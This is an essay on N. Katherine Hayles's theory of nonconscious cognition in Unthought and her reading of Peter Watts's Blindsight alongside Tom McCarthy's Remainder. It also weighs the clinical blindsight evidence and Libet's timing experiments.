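# N. Katherine Hayles's Reading of Peter Watts's "Blindsight": Intelligence without Consciousness

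## What does Hayles mean by cognition without consciousness?

In *Unthought: The Power of the Cognitive Nonconscious* (2017), the American literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles argues that most cognition goes on without consciousness, in people, in other organisms and in machines. Hayles took a master's degree in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 1969 and worked as an industrial research chemist before completing a doctorate in English in 1977. The book covers neuroscience, plant biology and computing, and its fourth chapter discusses the novels *Remainder* (2005) by Tom McCarthy and *Blindsight* (2006) by Peter Watts. In *Blindsight*, a crew from Earth meets aliens who are highly intelligent but have no self-awareness.

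Maura Pilotti, in a 2017 review of *Unthought*, asked whether peer-reviewed research would not make the same points more precisely than novels. Hayles had already given one answer in her 2014 essay *Cognition Everywhere*. She reasoned that if nonconscious cognition is becoming more important in daily life, recent fiction ought to show its influence, though only as conscious writers restage it. The chapter itself suggests another answer. Romén Reyes-Pechl, in the British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Unthought*, quotes her on how the two novels show the extent to which ordinary behaviour relies on nonconscious processes, and how badly consciousness copes when "stripped of these resources". A novelist can continue a story after taking away one part of a character's mind, but an experimenter mostly cannot isolate a part this way.

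### The definition

In *Unthought*, Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with ..." (quoted in Daniel Punday, *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, Electronic Book Review, 2018). She uses nearly every word of this definition in a special sense.

Hayles wants a definition of information closer to biology. Engineers usually follow the mathematician Claude Shannon, who defined information as a quantity that depends on how probable a message is, not on what it is about. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), a dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson, she prefers the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase, a "difference that makes a difference". By this definition, a fall in temperature is information for an organism that responds to it.

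For Hayles, to interpret is to choose among alternatives, but "choose" does not imply free will. She means "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action". A process interprets when it could go more than one way and the incoming information determines which. Context is whatever surrounds a signal and determines what it signals. In the dialogue with Sampson, Hayles gives the example of a cell membrane whose proteins fold so that they can detect alien bacteria; for that cell, contact signals an invader to attack. She takes her account of meaning from the philosopher John Dewey, who located the meaning of an action in its consequences. For living things, the most basic level of meaning is survival. Meaning of this kind does not require understanding, so plants and bacteria qualify as cognitive. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2018) treats cognition as a spectrum,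 with plants near the bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals towards the top.

Hayles's standard contrast is between a glacier, which cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny plain, and a tree, which moves its leaves to catch the most sun. She counts this movement as a choice, although the tree's genes program it. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) gives a fuller example of a deciduous tree in autumn. As temperatures drop, the tree withdraws sap from its branches, and its leaves grow fragile and fall. The tree responds to the cold as a sign of the coming winter. She adds that this involves no abstract idea of winter, only linked changes that proved reliable over the history of the species.

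Sunlight affects the glacier too, since ice melts faster on the sunny plain. Unlike the tree, though, the glacier does not meet the definition, because it could not have responded in any other way and melting is no worse for it than staying frozen.

Predictability cannot be what separates them. In the 2014 essay, Hayles mentions that anyone who knew the forces could calculate a glacier's path precisely, but someone who knew enough plant physiology could also calculate the leaf's turn, and programmatic choices are exactly the kind one can calculate. Purpose distinguishes them better. Hayles calls it an "intention toward". For example, termites that follow simple rules and chemical trails produce a mound that protects the colony, though no termite plans it. But purpose is not enough, because a hammer also has one and Hayles denies it cognition. The system must also adapt, and it typically consists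 of many parts that feed back on one another.

A sceptic will say that we can fully explain what the leaf does in terms of light receptors, hormones and cell growth, without using the word "meaning". That seems right. It doesn't refute Hayles, but it shows that she is proposing where to draw the line around cognition. The merit of her proposal depends on whether the things she counts as cognitive (leaves, immune cells, trading programs, much of the human brain) have enough in common to be worth grouping.

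### Three layers

Hayles sorts everything into three layers and calls the top one the modes of awareness. *Nonconscious Cognitions*, the opening chapter of *Unthought* (Hayles, 2017), divides this layer further. Core consciousness is an awareness of self and others that humans share with many mammals and some sea creatures, such as the octopus. Higher consciousness, which perhaps a few other primates also have, involves language, abstract reasoning and the inner monologue from which people build an autobiography. Hayles also includes the unconscious in a modest sense, meaning a background scanning of the surroundings whose results easily reach consciousness. For example, a driver who is lost in thought turns their attention back to the road when the car in front brakes.

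Nonconscious cognition lies below that, where introspection cannot reach. In a human brain it assembles signals about the state of the body into a coherent picture, makes sights and sounds appear consistent across space and time, and picks out patterns too subtle for consciousness to detect. Hayles thinks its most important function may be to keep consciousness from being overwhelmed by sensory information. Interviewed by Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, she distinguished it from Freud's unconscious, which he built out of repressed material and which therefore requires consciousness to come first. Nonconscious cognition precedes consciousness and is far older. She also said that it is in continuous communication with consciousness. It can be both inaccessible and in communication if the processing stays hidden and some of its results reach consciousness, which is how Pilotti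 reads her.

The bottom layer consists of material processes, such as those of a glacier or the chemical and electrical activity that gives neurons their powers. Everything above depends on it. Sampson (2020), in *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences*, objects that the boundary between this layer and cognition creates a "stark categorical divide", with algorithms and bacteria on one side and stones and hurricanes on the other. Hayles had conceded in 2014 that the distinction between material processes and complex systems may not always be clear cut, and she invited argument about where it falls.

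Hayles also distinguishes cognition from thinking. In 2014 she reserved "thinking" for what conscious beings do, so all thinking is cognition, but much cognition is not thinking. In *Unthought* she defines thinking by a list of high-level operations, including abstract reasoning, verbal language, proving theorems and composing music, and associates these with higher consciousness. An unconscious creature that proves theorems does not think by the 2014 definition, but by the later one it performs the operations of thinking without the consciousness that usually accompanies them. Hayles opens the same chapter of *Unthought* by tracing the belief that consciousness and advanced thinking necessarily go together to "anthropocentric projection", so she can hardly exclude such a creature by definition.

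### What consciousness costs

The 2014 essay charges consciousness with three costs, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

The first is that consciousness edits out what does not fit. Hayles relies on two experiments. In one, people watch a video of players passing a basketball and count the passes, and partway through someone in a gorilla suit walks across the court. She reports that a majority saw nothing unusual. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), the original study, found that slightly more than half missed the gorilla. But half the versions used a woman with an umbrella instead, and across all versions 46 percent of 192 observers missed the intruder. In the other experiment, a man asks a pedestrian for directions, two workmen carry a large wooden panel between them, and a different man carries on the conversation. Hayles says most people did not notice.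 The samples in the original study (Simons and Levin, 1998) were tiny, but most pedestrians did miss the switch, eight of fifteen in the first version and eight of twelve in the second.

Hayles argues that consciousness distorts anomalies to keep the world coherent. But the gorilla results suggest that attention matters at least as much. Viewers following the team in black noticed the black gorilla far more often than those following the team in white, though the gorilla was equally bizarre for both. People also miss events that are not bizarre. Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* describes a later experiment in which people jogged behind an assistant, counting how often he touched his hat, and ran past a staged beating. Over 40 percent missed it in daylight and 65 percent at night. The article also notes that ignoring distractions is useful because it lets people concentrate.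 Whether consciousness is responsible for these lapses depends on how closely one ties it to attention, which Hayles does not discuss.

*Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer work that found evidence of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen the object. This could support Hayles, who told Damiani that the nonconscious registers the strange events that consciousness screens out. But people may also have seen the object faintly and been reluctant to say so, in which case consciousness screened out less than she supposes.

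The second drawback is slowness. Hayles cites the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet here, but she gets his experiment wrong. In her summary, the muscles start to move before subjects indicate that they have decided to raise their arms. In Libet's 1983 study, people flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it and noted the position of a fast-moving clock spot when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before an unplanned movement. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, after the brain activity had begun but before the muscles moved.

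Even the corrected finding has lost some of its force. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued in 2012 that the build-up may be partly a by-product of averaging. Suppose that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Line up many such movements, average the recordings backwards from each, and a smooth rise appears, although no decision had been made when the rise began. On this account the decision falls much closer to the felt urge. (Dehaene is also one of the neuroscientists on whom Hayles draws in *Unthought*.)

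The "missing half-second" that Hayles mentions in the same passage comes from earlier work, in which Libet stimulated the exposed brains of surgical patients and found that a weak current had to last about half a second before they felt anything. Her argument depends on this lag between a stimulus and awareness of it, which the reinterpretation of the readiness potential does not affect. Hayles notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a critic of Libet's methods, accepts a lag of several hundred milliseconds. She adds that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to recognise a checkmate and most people need a second or more to register something consciously, while trading programs act in one to five milliseconds. By her account, the delay is negligible in many settings but starts to matter when people deal with machines that can exploit it.

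The third cost is the self. Hayles quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio, for whom consciousness makes imagination "first and foremost about the individual", and draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that the self is a model the brain fails to recognise as a model. She concludes that the faculty that makes people aware of themselves also leads them to believe that they are the most important actors in every scene and can control the consequences of their actions. She cites climate change as evidence that they cannot. She offers no experiment for this broad conclusion, and admits that the costs are difficult to calculate. By her own account, many other mammals have core consciousness, but only humans have altered the climate, so a sense of self cannot fully explain climate change.

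### What it is still for

Hayles still thinks consciousness is useful. She follows Damasio in thinking that the self, illusion or not, evolved because it makes an organism care about its own survival and so moves it to act. From Dennett and the philosopher Owen Flanagan she takes the idea of a workspace where the mind compares memories with expectations to project what will happen next. Consciousness also lets us see the world as coherent, so when a car passes behind a truck and comes out the other side, we correctly take it for the same car. Higher consciousness adds the ability to reason about one's own reasoning and to ask what things mean.

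The car and the swapped stranger are examples of the same mechanism, which benefits us in one case but not in the other. The self works in much the same way, supplying both the concern for survival and the self-importance. If so, removing the drawbacks would also remove the functions, and something else would have to perform them.

### Two borrowed cases and a distinction

Arguments about minds without consciousness often return to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He receives questions in Chinese through a slot, matches the shapes, copies out whatever the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that make sense to a Chinese reader, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the output. His critics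 commonly reply that the man is only one component, and that the question is whether the whole system understands.

Hayles objects instead that Searle makes computers look dumber than they are by reducing a sophisticated human being to the level of his rulebook. Yet she grants that one poem-generating program understands nothing of what its words mean. She and Searle are partly discussing different things, since he is asking about the comprehension of language, while meaning in her definition needs only consequences.

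Clinical blindsight, which gives Watts's novel its title, is a real condition. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report that they see nothing in part of the visual field. When asked to guess where a light flashed in that region, or which way a line tilts, some do far better than chance, so vision is guiding their answers even though they deny seeing. Researchers still dispute whether these patients have no visual experience in that region or a faint one that they do not count as sight. Patients also generally need someone to prompt the guess, and do not freely use the information their brains have detected.

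Self-awareness is a system's representation of itself as a self, while phenomenal experience is there being something it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain. A newborn with colic presumably has plenty of phenomenal experience but little self-awareness. A program that monitors its own memory and reports faults has at least a minimal representation of itself, but few people would conclude that it feels pain. Hayles seldom separates the two. She describes core consciousness as an awareness of self and others, and the experiments she cites test what people notice and can report. These experiments, such as the one in which many viewers miss a gorilla, support the claim that much cognition is inaccessible to introspection, but they can't show whether such cognition also happens without any feeling.

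## What happens in "Blindsight", and how does Hayles read it?

Siri Keeton, who narrates *Blindsight*, had half of his brain removed as a child to stop his epilepsy. The novel begins when he is eight. He watches a gang of children beat up his only friend, Robert Paglino, and notices that he does not especially want to help. He helps anyway, because he remembers inspirational stories about people who stuck up for the underdog. He hits two of the attackers from behind with a rock and breaks a third one's cheekbone, then wonders why the sound gives him no satisfaction. Paglino backs away and says the real Siri died in the operation and some other child grew back out of what was left.

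One of the fleeing boys calls Siri a zombie, which is also what philosophers call a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Siri isn't a zombie in this sense, since he feels a faint but unmistakable anger in the same scene. He also finds that he has raised his fists without remembering doing it. He seems to have lost the effortless sense of what other people feel, so he watches them, works out the rules they follow and copies them. He even uses checklists to choose his friends.

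As an adult he uses this substitute to earn his living as a synthesist, observing specialists too advanced for ordinary people to follow and reporting on them in terms that mission control can use. He doesn't need to understand what they know, because he can read their faces, pauses and gestures as patterns, and "patterns carry their own intelligence". Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts’ Blindsight* quotes this line and calls him a Chinese Room, after Searle's man with the rule book. The comparison fits his method, but both Siri and the man in the room are conscious.

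### The crew and the ship

In 2082 tens of thousands of alien probes burn up over Earth in a precise grid, apparently after surveying the whole planet. A ship called *Theseus* goes to investigate a signal. Siri wakes from hibernation almost five years late and finds that the ship has changed course for the Oort cloud, the region of comets at the edge of the solar system. There the crew discover an enormous object, which introduces itself as Rorschach.

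His colleagues have all altered themselves for their work. Isaac Szpindel, the biologist, has so many artificial senses that he can't feel his own fingertips without help. Susan James, the linguist, shares her brain with three other personalities. Amanda Bates, the soldier, commands a force of robots. Siri cannot read Robert Cunningham, the reserve biologist, at first because he looks only at Cunningham's flesh. Network Ecologies points out that he can do so only after he realises that Cunningham's body language extends into his equipment. Cunningham did not choose the equipment freely. He tells Siri that people can either be useless or try to compete with the vampires and the AIs.

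The vampires are an extinct species that preyed on humans, and geneticists have brought them back for their intelligence. One of them, Jukka Sarasti, commands the mission. The ship's AI, which everyone calls the Captain, speaks only to him. Some parts of the ship work without even the Captain. In an emergency, the hatches would slam shut well before a human could make sense of the alarm, and no computer controls them. Siri describes these as the ship's reflexes.

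### Rorschach's English

Rorschach hails *Theseus* in several human languages and soon speaks fluent English, apparently having learned by listening to human radio traffic. James and another of her personalities, Sascha, question it for days. When it asks about their cousins, Sascha answers with a deliberately tangled sentence about cousins who lie about the family tree "with nieces and nephews and Neanderthals". Rorschach replies that it would like to know about this tree.

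Bates thinks Rorschach has asked for clarification, but Sascha says it has only asked a follow-up question, which is a "different thing entirely". Her sentence contained three ambiguities, and a listener trying to understand it would have had to resolve them or ask which meaning she intended. Rorschach instead picked out a noun and kept the conversation going. One such exchange proves little, since people also let confusing remarks pass and ask about the part they caught. But James sees this repeatedly and concludes that Rorschach has learned how people string words together without learning what the words are about.

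### The scramblers

The crew then make a series of short trips into Rorschach. Radiation there would kill them within hours, and magnetic fields cause neurological disorders, including the delusion of being dead. They find fast, nine-legged creatures, which they call scramblers. They kill one and capture two. Szpindel dies during the expeditions, and Cunningham takes over as biologist.

He finds that a scrambler has far more processing power than a human brain but uses nearly all of it to run its complicated muscles and sense organs. Scramblers also need Rorschach's fields to stay alive, so they are more like white blood cells in its body than passengers. This evidence suggests that they should not be clever, but the captives solve harder and harder puzzles when the crew uses pain to make them respond.

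A free scrambler has already done something more impressive by moving unseen while a person looked straight at it. Human eyes jump from point to point several times a second. Vision largely shuts down during each jump, and the brain covers the gaps so that the world looks continuous. Cunningham works out that a scrambler can detect the activity of a person's nerves at a distance, move only while the eyes are jumping, and freeze before sight returns. The creature had apparently devised this trick at short notice, against a species it hardly knew.

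Sarasti attacks Siri without warning and maims his hand, to break through his detachment and make him grasp what the crew are dealing with. Siri then asks the reader to imagine being a scrambler, with intellect and plans but no awareness of anything. The scrambler intercepts human broadcasts, which are full of people talking about themselves, their feelings and what they think of one another. It can analyse the grammar but finds nothing it can use, and the signal is too orderly to be noise. It concludes that somebody is sending nonsense disguised as information to waste its resources, so it treats ordinary human conversation as an attack.

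### Sarasti and the Captain

The novel is less definite about the vampires. They can hold several lines of thought at once, and Sarasti speaks as though everything were happening in the present, but these traits could indicate a different sort of awareness as easily as a lack of it. Late in the book, Siri guesses from the species' history that vampires must have been sentient to some degree, in a dreamlike way, and that evolution was removing what remained. Nobody tests Sarasti as the crew test the captives, and Siri is an uncertain witness. When he first describes Sarasti, he remarks that he would have recognised a murderer at once if Sarasti were human, so he knows that his categories for people do not apply to vampires.

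Sarasti dies in the final battle, and the Captain then uses his body to talk to Siri, explaining that people dislike taking orders from machines. Network Ecologies takes this to mean that Sarasti had been a conduit for the AI's decisions all along. If so, most of what the reader learns about how vampires think comes from a vampire who may not have been speaking for himself. The Captain's own awareness is just as unclear, since it hardly ever addresses the crew and nobody has the chance to question it.

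The Captain destroys Rorschach by sacrificing *Theseus* and its antimatter, and sends Siri on a decades-long journey home in a shuttle to report. Siri gathers from messages he receives on the way that the vampires have probably overthrown the people who revived them, and he thinks he may end up as the only sentient being in the universe. In the prologue, which he narrates from the shuttle, he says the mission spared him the worse fate befalling Earth, "or the better one", depending on one's point of view.

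### Why Hayles pairs it with "Remainder"

Hayles discusses the two novels together in *The Costs of Consciousness*, the last chapter of the first part of *Unthought*. Both narrators have suffered brain damage, and Hayles reads both as showing that consciousness cannot function as before without its nonconscious support.

McCarthy's unnamed narrator has a more ordinary injury than Siri's. Something falls on him from the sky, and he wakes from a months-long coma with a poor memory and damaged proprioception, the sense that lets people know where their limbs are without looking. He has to spend a week learning to lift a carrot by picturing each part of the movement. Then he picks up a real carrot, which has weight and texture, and his muscles lock. In *Epiphanic Repetitions*, a master's thesis partly about *Remainder*, Chang (2024) quotes the narrator's complaint that this carrot was "more active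 than me".

He receives £8.5 million in compensation and spends it trying to recover the feeling of acting naturally. He has a building reconstructed from a half-remembered scene, hires people to live in it, and directs their movements and those of the cats. Later he has actors perform a street shooting in slow motion. For his last project he sends his performers to rob a real bank. The book ends with him in a hijacked plane, flying figures of eight as the fuel runs down.

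Hayles argues, as Chang reports with page references, that the narrator of this novel can no longer rely on nonconscious cognition to filter and combine his sensations after his injury, so he tries to do that work deliberately through the re-enactments. She considers them a poor replacement and takes his strict control of their timing as a sign of this. Chang attributes the slow motion to the limits of conscious planning, which can copy the repetitive pattern of the lost processing but not its speed.

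Without its usual support, consciousness next demands control over every detail, which Hayles calls the "imperialism of higher consciousness". Her example is the narrator's attempt to adjust the pace of the sunlight to suit a re-enactment. She takes this to show how much of his environment he believes he can control. By the end, he also treats other people as materials for the project.

Hayles's reading of *Remainder* improves on her 2014 essay, which blamed the self for people's exaggerated belief in their own control but did not explain why the belief should grow worse in some circumstances than in others. In *Remainder*, the narrator needs to control everything because he has lost the nonconscious processes that used to take care of things for him. But this makes the fault harder to count as a drawback of consciousness in general, because it arises when something else has broken. A healthy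 person, whose nonconscious cognition works, might show much less of it. McCarthy also invented the narrator, so the case can suggest how such a mind might go wrong but can't show that real ones do.

Chang accepts Hayles's warning but thinks the novel is more than a warning. In Chang's reading, the loops and repetitions take over some functions of the damaged nonconscious, and the narrator is right to look for such a substitute outside his own head. Chang points to Naz, the manager who runs the re-enactments, whose eyes go blank while he calculates and who becomes almost an external organ for the narrator. This fairly describes how the scheme operates, but the plane running out of fuel supports Hayles on whether it works.

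### What "Blindsight" adds

Like McCarthy's narrator, Siri has to learn a replacement for something that was once automatic. The comparison follows from Hayles's stated reason for pairing the novels, but it is imperfect. McCarthy's narrator struggles to lift a carrot to his mouth, whereas Siri makes a profession of his learned substitute. Siri's surgeons also took out half his brain, which removed more than nonconscious processes. Paglino says that part of Siri was in that half, and nothing in the story proves him wrong. The statement that consciousness cannot carry on as before applies to Siri mainly in the sense that people who knew him can tell the difference.

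With the scramblers, Watts removes consciousness and leaves the rest of cognition, whereas McCarthy's *Remainder* removes the nonconscious support that consciousness normally relies on. By Hayles's definitions, the scramblers are plainly cognitive, since they interpret signals, choose among responses and survive or die by the results. Rorschach's conversation would also qualify, because it uses words to influence what the crew do, which is enough for meaning in her sense. This does not mean that Rorschach understands English. In a later essay that Chang summarises, Hayles distinguishes people, who speak from a model of the world, from the language model GPT-3, which has only "a model of language". James's diagnosis of Rorschach is very close to Hayles's description of GPT-3.

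The 2014 essay described the drawbacks of consciousness without mentioning *Blindsight*. Read with those drawbacks in mind, the novel adds an opponent that does not have them. People who miss a gorilla in a video come to no harm, but in *Blindsight* a scrambler exploits the gap in human perception. Its trick with the eye jumps matches the essay's criticism that consciousness is slow and edits perception, and its reaction to human chatter matches the criticism that consciousness is self-centred.

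However, both matches are weaker than they look. In Hayles's account, nonconscious cognition makes what people see consistent, and covering the gaps between eye movements is that kind of job. By her own account, then, the scrambler is exploiting a nonconscious process, and a person with no consciousness but ordinary human eyes might be fooled too. The scene dramatises the limits of human vision and the advantage of great speed, but it doesn't isolate any disadvantage of consciousness.

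The broadcasts better illustrate the harm a self can do, because people talk about themselves so much that they sound hostile. Lacking a self also harms the scramblers, though they never learn this. They have no idea what a self is, so they mistake the messages for an attack, and Rorschach ends up in a war that destroys it. An intelligence that could represent other selves might have ignored the chatter.

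### A crown or a burden

Siri comes close to concluding that consciousness was a mistake that evolution is correcting. Hayles doesn't go that far. Near the end of her chapter, in a sentence that the BSLS review quotes, she writes that whether consciousness is "a crown or a burden, or both together" needs reconsidering in the larger context of "planetary cognitive ecology". By this she means all the people, other organisms and machines that process information and affect one another. She adds "and perhaps beyond planetary as well", presumably with Watts's aliens in mind.

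She agrees with the novel that high intelligence need not come with consciousness, and that consciousness has drawbacks. She departs from it with the words "or both together", which allow consciousness to have drawbacks and still be worth having. This is consistent with the rest of *Unthought*. In *Nonconscious Cognitions* she says she wants a more balanced view of human cognition and denies that she wants to ignore what conscious thought has achieved. Reyes-Pechl reads her as changing the role of consciousness without diminishing it. Kortekallio (2021), in *Ei-tietoinen kognitio monitieteisenä käsitteenä*, a Finnish review of the book, reports that Hayles calls for more human cognition in military drones and stock trading, which she would have little reason to do if she shared Siri's conclusion.

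Kortekallio also finds that Hayles's interpretations of novels are mostly thematic. Towards the end of *Unthought*, Hayles suggests many ways the study of narrative could address nonconscious cognition, but she does not demonstrate them on a text. A thematic reading of *Blindsight* leaves out the important question of who is telling the story. Everything the reader learns about the scramblers comes from Siri, a conscious narrator who specialises in surfaces. Early in the book, he tells readers to imagine being Siri Keeton, waking in pain from hibernation, and most can. Later he asks them to imagine being a scrambler. If he is right about scramblers, they have no experience to imagine, so readers can only picture a conscious creature and try to subtract the consciousness.

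## Does the novel show that intelligence can do without consciousness?

*Blindsight* suggests three conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first, and weakest, is that much of the cognition in conscious beings is nonconscious. The second is that a being could be highly intelligent and have no consciousness at all. The third, and strongest, is that consciousness is a handicap that natural selection would remove where it could. Hayles accepts only the first two, though a reader can accept the first and reject the others.

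### The evidence from clinical blindsight

Clinical blindsight has long been a standard example of nonconscious cognition. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to demonstrate it, and the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues then named it. One of their patients, DB, could tell shapes apart and detect movement in his blind field when he had to choose an answer, but he attributed his successes to coincidence.

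*Unconscious knowledge*, a 2011 survey, describes abilities that are closer to ordinary behaviour than prompted guessing is. People with blindsight may shape their hands correctly to grasp an object they say they can't see, or walk around obstacles in a room without being prompted.

Sceptics suggest that these patients do see faintly, but say they see nothing because they set a high bar for what counts as seeing. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested this on GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They flashed a triangle, a circle or a square on a screen, and GR pressed one button to report whether she had seen it and another to say which shape it was. Of 33 shapes in the blind area, she reported seeing seven and identified six of those correctly. She also correctly identified 12 of the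 26 she said she had not seen.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but instead of answering yes or no, GR could report a clear image, an almost clear image, a weak glimpse or nothing. Her accuracy in the blind area rose with the clarity she reported, much as it did in the healthy part of her vision. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results looked almost the same as those from her yes-or-no answers, so she had apparently often answered "no" when she had partly seen something.

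This evidence comes from one patient and a few dozen trials, and GR had practised with the scale and discussed it with the experimenters beforehand. Her original score could also have been chance, since someone guessing at random among three shapes would get 12 or more out of 26 about one time in eight. So GR may not have been a strong case of blindsight, which limits what her results can tell us about patients who were.

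*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, a 2017 review, collects evidence against the view that blindsight is just dim ordinary sight. Surviving islands of visual cortex can explain blindsight in some patients, but several others have it with no working primary visual cortex. Vision in the blind field also works differently. In one experiment, researchers asked a patient known as GY to give the wrong location for a target, saying "lower" when it was in the upper half and vice versa. He could do this where he saw normally. In his blind field he tended to give the true location by mistake, and did so more often when the target was clearer. If he were simply seeing dimly, a clearer target should have helped him.

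However, *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, notes that some patients score better when asked whether they are "aware" of a signal than when asked whether they "see" it, as one would expect if cautious reporting were part of the explanation. Both sides could be right about different patients. Hayles's modest claim doesn't depend on which side is right. Even if GR consciously saw every shape, she, like everyone else, had no conscious access to the processing that turned light on her retina into a triangle.

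The dispute also bears on an objection that Daniel Punday raises in Electronic Book Review. Punday thinks Hayles treats scientific results as facts that humanists must take into account, even though each result comes from a discipline with its own rules. His example is her response to a debate between the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell about how far reason pervades everyday acts such as opening a door. Hayles found it remarkable that neither cited an experiment. Punday replies that philosophy proceeds by critique and thought experiment, and notes that Hayles herself says every description depends on a theory. He quotes her defence that without empirical support one can't separate what is the case from "ideologically driven fantasy".

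Hayles is right that a philosopher writing about perception should know about GR and GY. But the experiments have not settled the question, and the conclusion about GR changed when she had four response buttons instead of two. Scientists had not agreed on the finding before other disciplines took it up. That is a bigger problem here than the one Punday suggests, that findings change as they move between disciplines.

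### From one ability to a whole mind

Even the purest case of blindsight would be a conscious person with one nonconscious ability. GR understood her instructions, decided to cooperate and already knew what a triangle was. Her case doesn't show that a scrambler is possible, because consciousness might be unnecessary for any single task and still be necessary for all of them together, just as a football team can usually carry on without any one of its players but not without all of them.

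Many nonconscious skills also began as conscious ones. People learn to type by hunting for the letters and only later stop noticing their fingers. So even a long list of things that people do without awareness might include some that they had to learn consciously.

None of this makes the bolder claim false, and there are independent reasons to take it seriously. Stibel (2026) argues in *From chemistry to cognition* that cognition and consciousness have separate evolutionary origins. On his account, cognition deals with uncertainty about the world, such as where food is and what will happen next, while consciousness deals with conflict inside a creature that has something to lose. The two increasingly draw on each other as nervous systems grow, but they can still occur separately, so high cognitive performance does not establish that anything is conscious.

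We could use a computer that proves theorems as a real example of intelligence without consciousness only if we knew that it wasn't conscious. The cognitive neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, calls confident statements either way dubious.

The novel can't show that intelligence can do without consciousness. Watts decided that the scramblers would solve the crew's puzzles, and he could as easily have decided that they would fail. A novelist can also describe a perpetual-motion machine in convincing detail, but the machine still won't run. Watts does give a detailed case to anyone who finds it obvious that planning, deception or engineering requires consciousness. That person now has to say at which point in the story the scramblers would need it, and why. This is a useful question, and most stories about aliens never raise it because their aliens have selves like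 ours.

### What do the scramblers lack?

Siri says that scramblers are not aware of anything, which would rule out both self-awareness and phenomenal experience. The plot depends mostly on their lack of self-awareness.

If scramblers could feel pain but had no concept of self, human chatter about "me" and "you" would baffle them just as much, and the war would start in the same way. The novel would then be about intelligence without a self, which is a weaker claim than intelligence without consciousness. The crew's treatment of the captives would also be torture in the full sense. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025) gives some support to this possibility. It distinguishes basic arousal, which alarms the body when survival is at risk, from general alertness and reflexive self-consciousness, and gives each its own function. A creature could presumably have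 basic arousal without reflexive self-consciousness.

Suppose the opposite, that scramblers represent themselves as agents with interests but feel nothing. The misunderstanding becomes much harder to explain, because such a creature could work out that "I'm hungry" reports the state of a system that needs fuel, whether or not hunger feels like anything to it.

If the scramblers lack both a self and experience, as Siri says, the novel does describe the bolder claim in full. But Watts only asserts that they lack experience. That lack explains nothing in the story, because everything the scramblers get wrong about humans follows from their having no self.

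The claim that the scramblers have no self also needs qualification. To freeze the instant a person's eyes can see again, a scrambler has to track where its own body is and whether someone else can see it, which is already a kind of self-representation. Immune cells, one of Hayles's examples, also distinguish self from non-self, as she explains in Hayles and Sampson. The self that scramblers lack must be something richer, perhaps the idea of being someone in particular with a past and a point of view.

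The crew cannot decide any of this from the puzzles they give the captives. As Stibel remarks, performance can measure cognition, but nobody can test consciousness directly.

Tony Sampson, Hayles's partner in the published dialogue, would question how this choice is framed, because he doubts that the nonconscious is cognitive at all. He thinks the body first responds to the world through affect, a felt intensity that comes before any concept, and that emotion is affect captured by consciousness. In a later chapter, *Nonconscious Affect*, he adds that Hayles claims to leave the computer model of the brain behind but still uses its vocabulary of information flows and processing. He prefers the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that experience exists throughout nature and human consciousness is an unusual case of it. On that view, even a smart sensor might feel in some sense.

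Hayles replies in the dialogue that whether these bodily processes count as cognitive "depends on how one defines cognition", and that by her definition they do. She also counts affective responses as forms of cognition. She adds that she and Sampson have different goals. She wants terms that cover both people and computers, and a framework built on affect would not provide them, since they both think computers simulate emotions without having them.

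Her reply is fair, but it settles only what to call cognition. Sampson also claims that there is feeling below the level of consciousness, and a definition of cognition cannot establish whether that is true. He draws on the critic Steven Shaviro, who discusses *Blindsight* in his book *Discognition*. According to Sampson, Shaviro holds that plants feel the world they meet, although they have no concept of self. Such plants are nearly the reverse of the scramblers as Siri describes them, since they have feeling with very little intelligence. If even plants feel, it would be strange for a living animal that reacts to pain not to. But Shaviro and Whitehead have no test for feeling in a plant, and the crew have none for feeling in a scrambler.

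### Is consciousness worth its costs?

Siri leans towards the view that consciousness is on its way out. Watts is more cautious in the notes at the end of the novel. He says that many people have listed the costs of sentience, but hardly anyone has asked whether it is more trouble than it is worth. Most assume it must be worth it, or natural selection would have eliminated it already. Watts says they are probably right and that he hopes so, and he describes the book as a thought experiment. But he adds that the same argument could have been made for the dodo before it went extinct. Selection takes time, and a species that has survived so far may still die out.

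He is right that survival to date proves little. But the dodo did well enough on its island until people and their animals arrived, so its example shows that a trait can become a handicap when the competition changes. For consciousness to become a handicap in this way, there would have to be a competitor that does everything conscious creatures do without being conscious, because selection acts only on creatures that exist. The claim that consciousness is a handicap therefore depends on the claim that a whole intelligent being can do without it, which the novel had to assume.

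Listing the drawbacks of consciousness can't settle the question either. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but nobody concludes from this that evolution will remove it. We also need to know what the organism gets in return, and whether something that uses less energy would do the same job. *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, a paper from June 2026, observes that consciousness can't be a mere by-product if evolution is to explain its existence. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks consciousness has no effects can't claim that it slows us down. At most, they can claim that the machinery that produces it wastes energy.

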